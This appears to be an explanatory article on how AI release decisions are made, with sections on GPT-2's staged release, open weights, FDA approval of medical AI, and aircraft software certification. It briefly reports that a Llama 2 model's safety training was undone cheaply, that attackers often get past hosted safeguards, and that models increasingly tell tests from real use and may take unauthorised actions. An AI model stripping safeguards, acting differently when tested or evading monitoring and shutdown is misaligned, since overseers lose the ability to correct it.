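# Regulated access and open availability for powerful AI systems: how safety concerns shape release decisions

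## What are the ways of releasing an AI system?

A general-purpose AI system can do many kinds of tasks and isn't built for a single stated use. The same system can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. The company that built a system usually decides who may use it, in what form and after what checks. These rules make up the system's release regime.

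Developers' release choices range from keeping a system private to publishing everything needed to rebuild it. People have argued since 2019 about where in that range a given system belongs, and the stakes have risen with the abilities of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon.

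### Weights

Much of the argument concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights, also called parameters. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019), and the training procedure adjusted the weights until the predictions became good. The trained weights are stored in a file that costs almost nothing to copy, although training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the file and a strong enough computer can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples they choose.

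Developers limit misuse partly by training a model to refuse some requests, which changes its weights. Other safeguards, such as account monitoring and filters on requests and answers, usually run as separate programs on the developer's servers. Someone who obtains only the weights therefore gets a model without the monitoring or filters, and can try to train the refusals away.

### From internal use to full openness

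The most closed arrangement is internal use only, in which the developer runs the model on its own machines and nobody outside can send it a request. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher began this way. The developer keeps every option, including keeping the model secret. Outsiders benefit only if the company builds the model into a product, and they have to judge the model by the samples the company picks.

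Under restricted access, users vetted by the developer or a government reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved users in this way, which *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats as an early example of the approach. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) mentions a recent case, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public because of its cyberattack abilities. The developer can log each request, refuse some of them, change the model for everyone at once, and close an account. Vetted users gain a capability that others lack, though a few unvetted people also get access because users share passwords and screens.

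General availability is also hosted access, but almost anyone can sign up, as with ChatGPT. The developer can still monitor use, refuse requests, and update or withdraw the model, though it no longer knows much about its users and has to recognise misuse from their traffic. Users get a convenient service and can build products on the model through the API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. However, the developer can alter or retire a model that users have come to depend on.

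When a developer releases a model with open weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did with R1, anyone may download it. Users can run it on their own hardware, keep confidential data in-house, adapt it to a language or trade that the developer neglected, and use the same version for as long as they like. The developer can publish an improved version but can't make anyone install it. The developer can also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but a malicious user can ignore it.

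A fully open release adds the training data and the code. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, did this with its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models and the dataset behind them. Researchers can then trace a bias in a model's answers back to the data, check whether test questions appeared in the training data, or repeat the training with their own changes. Reporters often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. Llama, for example, comes with a restrictive licence and without its training code. Specialists also disagree about which models are fully open. Solaiman counts BLOOM, a multilingual model from a community of more than 1,000 researchers, as fully open, while Bengio and colleagues place it one step short because its licence restricts use.

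### What changes once the weights are public

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, identified five properties that distinguish open-weight models. Access is broader because restrictions on who may hold the weights are hard to enforce, as Meta found when it tried to limit the circulation of its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Users can customise the model more extensively by fine-tuning it, compressing it or removing parts of it. They can also adapt and run it locally without sending data to the developer, which matters to a hospital or a bank. The developer can't rescind access. By default, it also can't monitor or moderate use, although a company that hosts open models for others might agree to do some of that.

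The same properties produce the benefits and the dangers. For example, customisation lets a small team adapt a model to Thai, but it also lets someone remove the model's refusals. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Customers have done something similar to closed models through fine-tuning services, but the host can notice this and end the customer's access.

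Of the five, the inability to rescind access matters most in a release decision. A developer that regrets a hosted release can restrict access the same day. Once the weights are published, the developer can ask sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take the files down, which will stop many casual users, but existing copies will still work and their owners can share them. Any flaw discovered later will also remain in those copies. A leak can have the same result. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began.

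How much this matters for a particular model depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk its release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Access to the weights also has practical limits. The largest models need hardware that few people own, and researchers can't answer many scientific questions from the weights alone if the training data stay private.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

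When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, AI researchers were used to publishing their trained models. OpenAI published a paper, some code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI said it was unsure the decision was right and called it an experiment. It conceded that other groups had the skill to reproduce the work, but it wanted to keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field time for discussion.

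In May OpenAI turned this into a staged release, which widens access step by step with a check before each step. The timeline below follows Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode. (OpenAI's earliest posts give slightly lower counts for the same models.)

| 2019 | Weights released | Published with them |
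|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Between the stages of GPT-2's release, four universities and institutes studied the larger models under agreement with OpenAI. Some of their findings favored release and others favored caution. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the best of GPT-2's samples. That made OpenAI more cautious in August. By November the Cornell team had scored credibility by model size, and the full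 model got 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% or better.

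OpenAI released the full model on 5 November 2019, the date Synced (2019) gives, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its staff had watched public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people talking about misuse, mostly people with little technical skill, and the talk had died down by the middle of May. I would not be warranted to read this as an all-clear, 

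because watching forums cannot reveal what a state agency or a well-run criminal group is doing. Solaiman and colleagues admit as much, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with language models. Nor can anyone tell from the outcome whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous.

Other groups replicated GPT-2 despite the delay, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Students at Brown University published their version, partly to show that they could replicate the model. A student in Munich dropped his plan to publish after talking with researchers.

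Critics had objected from the first day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, who thought the model nothing special and suspected a bid for media attention. Packt Hub collected some of the critical posts, including Anima Anandkumar's accusation that OpenAI was spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. Mark Riedl, who thought the work good, said that withholding the model inflated its reputation while preventing replication. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make. The feared wave of abuse did not appear in those nine months, which favours the critics on GPT-2 itself. Their complaint about replication now looks weaker, because many groups managed to replicate the model.

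### The gradient of release and structured access

Most later work builds on two ideas from the following years. In 2023, Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, proposed treating release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API access, downloadable and fully open. The more open a release is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study the system, and the less control the developer has over the risks. Developers decide separately whether to vet users, which they can do with hosted, API or downloadable access. Staged release fits the gradient awkwardly because it is more a movement along it than a point on it. The gradient still revealed that developers closed or limited their language models more often after GPT-2. Large companies did so most with their most powerful models, while models below six billion parameters mostly stayed near the open end.

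Shevlane bases structured access on the observation that a model is both information and a tool. Publishing the weights gives users both, while a hosted service lets them use the tool without giving them the information. This approach requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, through either the model's design or procedures such as vetting. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around those rules by altering the model or building their own copy.

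Shevlane argued that withholding pieces of information is a poor substitute for regulated access. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model until they found replacement code online, and then they could use it without restriction. Publishing more or less information would not have limited them to good uses.

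An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives technology companies power over everyone else's work. Shevlane replied that a developer could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or governments could regulate those decisions. That answers the objection in principle, but someone still has to set up those bodies, and Solaiman pointed out that the organisation controlling access continues to make decisions that concentrate power.

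### Three sources of harm

The GPT-2 debate was mostly about misuse, where someone uses a system to help them do harm. Vetting users, monitoring use and having the system refuse harmful requests all directly address misuse, but open weights weaken all three. Attackers also still get past the safeguards on hosted systems at a high rate.

Errors in ordinary use, such as an invented source or faulty code, are a different problem. Vetting users does little to prevent them, because honest users encounter them too. Testing the system on the intended task helps, as does being able to correct faults afterwards. A host can send a correction to every user at once, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do, although publishing the weights lets more people look for faults.

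A system may also take actions that neither its user nor its developer authorised, for instance when it has access to other software and works alone for long periods. This can happen without a malicious user, or any outside user, so keeping a model for internal use does not remove the danger. Bengio and colleagues class both this loss of control and unreliability as malfunctions, but the two call for different precautions. Tests before release are less dependable against unauthorised action because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Monitoring a system and being able to shut it down therefore matter more, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can do neither with the copies others download.

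### Permission before use and availability by default

The maker of a medical device generally needs an authority's permission before anyone may use it. Developers of general-purpose AI have instead been able to release a system when they choose, unless someone finds a reason to stop it. OpenAI needed no one's approval for any stage of GPT-2's release. Solaiman found in 2023 that no standards body existed for release decisions, and in early 2026 most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. Where a maker needs permission, a lack of evidence about safety keeps the product off the market, whereas OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in part because it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

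## How does medical software win approval?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell most medical devices that carry a meaningful risk. Software counts as a device when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, apart from some functions that Congress has exempted. The purpose the maker states is called the product's intended use, and nearly everything else in the process depends on it. Before the product goes on sale, FDA staff examine whether the evidence supports that use, a step usually called premarket review.

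### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages. Most need no premarket review, though their makers must follow general rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including most software that reads medical images. For these, the FDA adds special controls, which are requirements for one type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III covers products like pacemakers that keep people alive or could do serious harm if they failed.

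A maker's route to market depends on the device's class and on whether anything like it is already on sale.

| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale (mostly Class II) | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, usually from laboratory tests and sometimes from clinical data |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind but of low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective under general and special controls, often with a clinical study |
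| Premarket approval | The device is in Class III | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, normally from clinical trials, plus details of how the company makes it |

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker compares a new device with an older one, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker has to show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the difference raises no new kind of safety question. The maker of a program that flags bleeding on brain scans, for example, might run it on several hundred stored scans and compare its answers with those of radiologists. The FDA usually does not ask for a trial on new patients. One weakness is that the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, and testing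 of the first device in the line may have been limited.

A new kind of device has no predicate, and by default the law puts it in Class III. The maker can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead. If the FDA agrees, other companies can use the device as a predicate, which lets competitors reuse some of the evidence the first company paid for.

In the European Union, the maker of any device above the lowest risk class hires a notified body instead of seeking permission from a central agency. A notified body is usually a private company that a national government has authorised to assess devices.

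### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if not treated in time. IDx, a company in Iowa, built IDx-DR to detect it in ordinary doctors' offices. A staff member photographs both eyes and sends the images to the software, which recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The company calls the system autonomous because no specialist checks the images first.

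No autonomous system of this kind was on the market, so IDx took the De Novo route and ran a trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography operated the camera after a short training course. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to establish who had the disease. Before the trial, IDx froze the software and committed to targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

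Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. The researchers could analyse results from 819 participants. IDx-DR detected more than mild retinopathy in 173 of the 198 who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The published paper reports 87.2% and 90.7%, which are corrected for the extra high-risk patients the researchers deliberately recruited. IDx funded the trial and its founder led the paper, but the company had no say in the Wisconsin grades.

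At the same rates, a larger share of referrals would be unnecessary in a clinic where the disease is rarer. If 100 of 1,000 patients had it, the software would catch about 87 of them and miss 13, and it would also refer about 95 healthy people. More than half of the referrals would be unnecessary, which is tolerable for a screening test because a specialist examines everyone it refers. The 13 missed patients would not learn they had the disease until their next test, if they came back for one.

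The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 as a Class II device for detecting more than mild diabetic retinopathy in adults with diabetes who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy before. Health care providers may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. The FDA advised against using it on pregnant patients and on people with certain symptoms or past eye treatments. The software does not screen for glaucoma or other eye diseases. In 2020 the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, through the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as the predicate.

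### What happens after a device goes on sale

The authorised use limits how a company may promote its device, but doctors can legally use the device for other purposes when they judge that it will help a patient.

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. They normally have 30 days to report. Hospitals have reporting duties too. Reporting works better for a broken pump than for diagnostic software, because a missed diagnosis may not be discovered for months and the patient's doctor may never connect it with the program.

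If a device turns out to be faulty, the company usually starts a recall itself, though the FDA can order one. A recall of software often means a corrected version or a warning to users, and the product stays in use. (The FDA also grades recalls from I to III, but there Class I is the most serious.)

### Predetermined change control plans

A maker generally needs to file a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for hardware that changes every few years but a heavy burden for a model that the maker could retrain every month, and it discourages companies from fixing or improving their software.

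With a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its original application, including how it will test each one, what result would count as a pass, and what new risks the change might bring. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can later release a change without going back to the FDA if the change falls within the plan and passes its tests. For instance, the maker of an eye-disease detector might plan to support a second camera and promise to release the update only if sensitivity and specificity stay above stated levels on a new set of images. Adding glaucoma detection would be a new intended use and would need a new submission.

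The first of these plans dates to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA accepted the plans case by case and wrote the general guidance later.

### How good is the evidence behind authorised devices?

The American Hospital Association counted more than 1,240 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation, according to *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The association was responding to an FDA request from autumn 2025, and the FDA has authorised more devices since. The association estimates that over 96% of AI-enabled devices came through the 510(k) route, according to the trade magazine 24x7, so few went through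 the kind of review that IDx-DR did.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which run the software on data from past patients. Only 17 of the summaries mentioned performance in different demographic groups. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, and randomised trials for only 22.

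A retrospective study can measure fairly well how often a program reads a scan correctly, but not whether doctors will trust it too much or whether it will work well with a new hospital's equipment. The public summaries are also incomplete, so FDA reviewers may have seen tests that these researchers did not. Still, recalls suggest that some of the gaps matter. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

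### Why generative AI defeats the usual tests

IDx-DR analyzes one kind of photograph and returns one of a few answers. A tester can collect representative photographs, run the software and count the errors. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, is much harder to test this way. A patient can type anything into a medical chatbot, in a conversation of any length, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day.

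On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA says the paper is not guidance, changes no policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The paper covers only products that count as medical devices, so it excludes much of what people ask general chatbots about their health.

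The FDA considers it impractical to test every input a generative AI-enabled medical device might receive, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). False answers can also look credible, so users may not notice them. Many of these devices run on another company's general-purpose model. The device maker may know little about how that company trained the model, and the company can change it at any time.

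It is unclear how far the FDA has gone in authorising generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. But Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a large language model, through the 510(k) route in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed medical protocol, under a clinician's supervision. The two accounts may differ over whether UpDoc counts as regulated generative AI, or over whether it was on sale.

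### Two axes of risk

The FDA proposes to judge each function of a device by what it does and how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. The scale for what a function does starts with those that give information without suggesting an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. It then moves to functions that direct the user towards an action, functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally functions that act alone. Innolitics relays several of the FDA's examples, four of which fit into a small grid.

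| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives information or advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises someone with chest pain on whether to go to an emergency department |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A device that only gives advice can therefore still be high-risk. The FDA also considers more than the wording of the advice, because a more specific and personal answer directs the user more strongly even if it avoids words like "should". *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also start with general facts and drift towards instructions, so the FDA would consider how whole conversations are likely to go.

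The FDA is considering whether devices for patients pose a greater risk than devices for doctors, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. Devices that tell people when to seek care can make two kinds of error. If a chatbot reassures someone who is having a heart attack, the delay could be fatal. A chatbot could avoid that mistake by sending everyone to hospital, but this would cause needless anxiety and expense, and people might stop listening to it. The FDA wants makers to count both kinds of error.

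### Testing competency in two stages

Medical schools and licensing boards test trainees on a sample of skills rather than on every patient they will ever meet, have them practise under supervision, and monitor them to some extent afterwards. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI devices. Makers would test the finished product, including all its instructions and filters, because a general-purpose model can behave differently once a company has built a device around it.

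The first stage is benchmarking, or testing the device on large sets of cases away from patients. The FDA lists ten areas to test, and a maker would choose among them according to the device's use and risk. Three concern safety: whether the device recognises emergencies, whether it keeps to its purpose when users try to push it beyond that, and whether it admits uncertainty. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also score lower. Four more areas cover clinical skill, including calculating doses and asking the right follow-up questions. The FDA would also have makers repeat and rephrase questions to check that the answers stay consistent, and compare results for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy. The last area applies to agentic devices, which plan and carry out several steps on their own. Such a device should, for example, stop for human approval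 before doing something irreversible.

Device makers would set the pass marks in advance, and the graders would be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. The FDA leaves open the option of using another language model as a grader if it is equally independent. If a public test set's questions were in the model's training data, the model could score well by recalling the answers.

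The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks that good test scores carry over to real care. The FDA describes five methods, and exposure to patients generally increases from the first to the last:

- The maker runs the device on records from real past patients.
- The device works alongside normal care, but clinicians don't see its outputs. This is known as shadow deployment.
- Trained actors play patients with set conditions and talk to the device.
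- Clinicians review what the device did in real cases.
- The maker runs a prospective study, which follows new patients and may be a randomised trial.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. Many medical questions have no single right answer, so it suggests judging the device against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or against the median clinician in practice. The choice could matter a great deal, because a panel that confers may well do better than the median clinician.

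### Moving some of the evidence to after the sale

The two stages would still leave more uncertainty than a trial of a narrow device like IDx-DR does. The FDA therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watch for a gradual decline in performance.

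Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, because its clients would save money before launch. The argument is persuasive for a product that keeps changing. However, monitoring detects a failure only after patients have been exposed to it, so the trade is easier to justify for a device that suggests skin creams than for one that adjusts insulin.

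Changes are harder to handle than they were for older software. The maker could use the first benchmark results as a baseline and repeat the tests after each change. A change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render points out that makers may struggle to specify changes to a generative system in advance. A plan also helps little when another company changes the underlying model without warning. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect such changes, and one possibility is a contract that requires the other company to notify them.

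The FDA has also suggested a voluntary confidential file in which a model's developer could describe its training data, known failures and promises about updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file would not mean that the model was approved, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to submit one.

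### Objections and next steps

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two-axis idea in general. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), however, it complained that neither makers nor reviewers could tell consistently where a device belongs on the axes. Two reviewers might disagree over whether the same answer informs a patient or directs one. The Chamber also feared that the grid could become a new classification system in practice, with sharp jumps in requirements between neighbouring boxes, so that companies would design products to fall just inside the easier box. It proposed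 clear criteria with worked examples. Covington had noted in August that the FDA also does not explain how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III.

The Chamber also disliked the word "competency", because it could suggest that a device has a doctor's general ability. It wanted tests of specific tasks under the intended use. The disagreement is partly about wording, since the FDA would also tailor the tests to the use. But the concern is reasonable, because a doctor who passes an exam on one topic has usually learned much else, and nobody can assume this of a language model. In the United States, the states license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* covers a separate worry that the FDA may lack authority over devices able to do a doctor's work.

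Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers the two stages essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under names that might confuse people. She thinks the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a maker should specify what a device with varied and changing outputs is supposed to do, and that without an answer it has no sound basis for setting a pass mark. She also notes that the FDA has offered to accept evidence gathered after sale in guidance on other devices, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

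People in the field have disagreed for some time about whether the existing rules are enough. In early 2025 AdvaMed, the device industry's lobby group, argued that the FDA already had the powers it needed for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated, as Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*. When the FDA later asked about monitoring AI devices in use, patients wanted stronger reporting and device companies wanted no new requirements, according to MedTech Dive.

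In early November 2026 the FDA still planned to develop a policy on generative AI devices. Covington expects formal guidance to take months or years, based on the FDA's earlier work on AI, which began with a discussion paper in 2019. Congress may act in the meantime. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft bill called the PATIENT AI Act and is taking comments until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*, the bill would give the FDA new authority to review software changes on a rolling basis and specify which AI products fall under the FDA and which under the federal office for health information technology.

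## How is aircraft software certified?

Aviation authorities decide how closely to examine software based on what could go wrong on the aircraft and how bad it would be, whereas the FDA's review starts from what a device is for. An aircraft maker needs a type certificate before airlines can fly a new model. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU. Authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft, an engine or a piece of equipment, so the same program may need another review before it flies on a different aircraft. A company that wants to add equipment to an existing model can apply for a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change.

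### Failure conditions

Engineers first list what each system does, then work out what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. Wheel brakes, for example, might not work on landing, or might come on during take-off. Engineers call each case a failure condition and grade it by its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else at risk. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes one way for makers of large aircraft to comply with the main safety rule for onboard systems. The last column gives the software level that normally goes with each grade.

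| Grade | Typical effects | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
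| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | A |

The rule requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". In practice, the maker has to show that the condition is not expected to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators who worked on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that risk equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. However, it doesn't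 accept a calculated rate below the limit as proof if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

A maker also has to show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe, almost regardless of how unlikely it is. Designers therefore install backups and check that one event, such as a loss of electrical power, would not disable both the main system and its backup. They also have to look for hidden failures, such as a broken backup pump that nobody notices until the main pump stops.

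Probabilities work well for parts that wear out, such as pumps, because a manufacturer can count how often thousands of similar ones have failed. A software error is a mistake in the design, and every copy of the program contains it. Two computers running identical programs will probably make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second is a poor backup for the first. Engineers cannot reliably calculate a failure rate for such mistakes in advance, so they instead control how people write and check the program.

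### What DO-178C requires

The usual standard for certifying aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has five design assurance levels, A to E, and a program's level depends on how severe a failure it could cause. A flight control program that could crash the aircraft belongs in Level A. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, Level C 62, Level D 26 and Level E none.

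A team writing Level A software starts with requirements for the whole aircraft and derives increasingly detailed software requirements from them, until a programmer can write code from the result. The team records which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it. Reviewers can then find requirements that nobody implemented, and code that serves no requirement and might do something unexpected.

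The team also measures structural coverage, which is how much of the program its tests have exercised. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and either the landing gear or the flaps are up. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement, and a single test that sets off the warning would run the statement that sounds it. At Level B, they also have to include a case where the warning stays silent. At Level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, which takes at least four tests:

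- The aircraft is low with the gear up and the flaps down, and the warning sounds.
- The aircraft is high with the gear up and the flaps down, and the warning stays silent.
- The aircraft is low with the gear and flaps both down, and the warning stays silent.
- The aircraft is low with the gear down and the flaps up, and the warning sounds.

Level A has 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the person who did the work must check it. Level C requires this for five objectives. The checker can work for the same company. Meeting the objectives makes the program much less likely to depart from its requirements, but a team can meet all of them and still build the wrong thing if the requirements were wrong.

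### The arithmetic of testing

A maker might hope to skip this work by flying the finished software until it had proved itself. To see why that fails, suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

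e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, and T ≈ 3/λ

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is about 3 billion hours. One aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly that long, even flying day and night for 8,760 hours a year. A fleet of 1,000 would need about 340 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The flights would also have to include rare weather and equipment faults about as often as real service does. If the company changed the software, it could no longer assume that the earlier hours applied to the new version.

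Testing is more feasible for milder failures. Checking software against the "major" limit of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 aircraft flying continuously would complete in roughly four months.

The FAA accepts exhaustive testing, which tries every possible input, for simple systems but considers it impossible or impractical for complex ones because they have too many states to identify or test. Certification therefore relies on disciplined design, analysis and review. The case for this method depends on engineering judgement and the record of aircraft already in service, because meeting the objectives of DO-178C does not prove that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

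### Why neural networks fit these methods badly

DO-178C assumes that people design software's behaviour in steps they can explain, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its trained weights. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, identifies the loss of traceability as the main problem. For example, if an engineer requires a camera system to detect another aircraft at a certain distance, nobody can turn that into a requirement for one particular weight out of thousands, or show that all the weights together cover the original requirement.

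The program that runs the network is ordinary software, and engineers can check that it multiplies and adds the weights correctly. But structural coverage loses most of its value, because many networks perform nearly the same sequence of calculations on every image. Testing one photograph might run almost every line of code, and the team would still know very little about how the network handles other photographs.

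Failure analysis is also harder with a trained network. Engineers normally list the ways a component can go wrong and trace each one's effect on the aircraft. The FAA warns that they may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in the first place.

Engineers can't predict how the neural networks closest to use on aircraft will respond to inputs they haven't tried. Some descriptions attribute this problem to randomness, which is misleading for these networks because, once trained, they can be fixed calculations that give the same answer to the same input every time. For example, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European working group on aviation standards for AI, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic.

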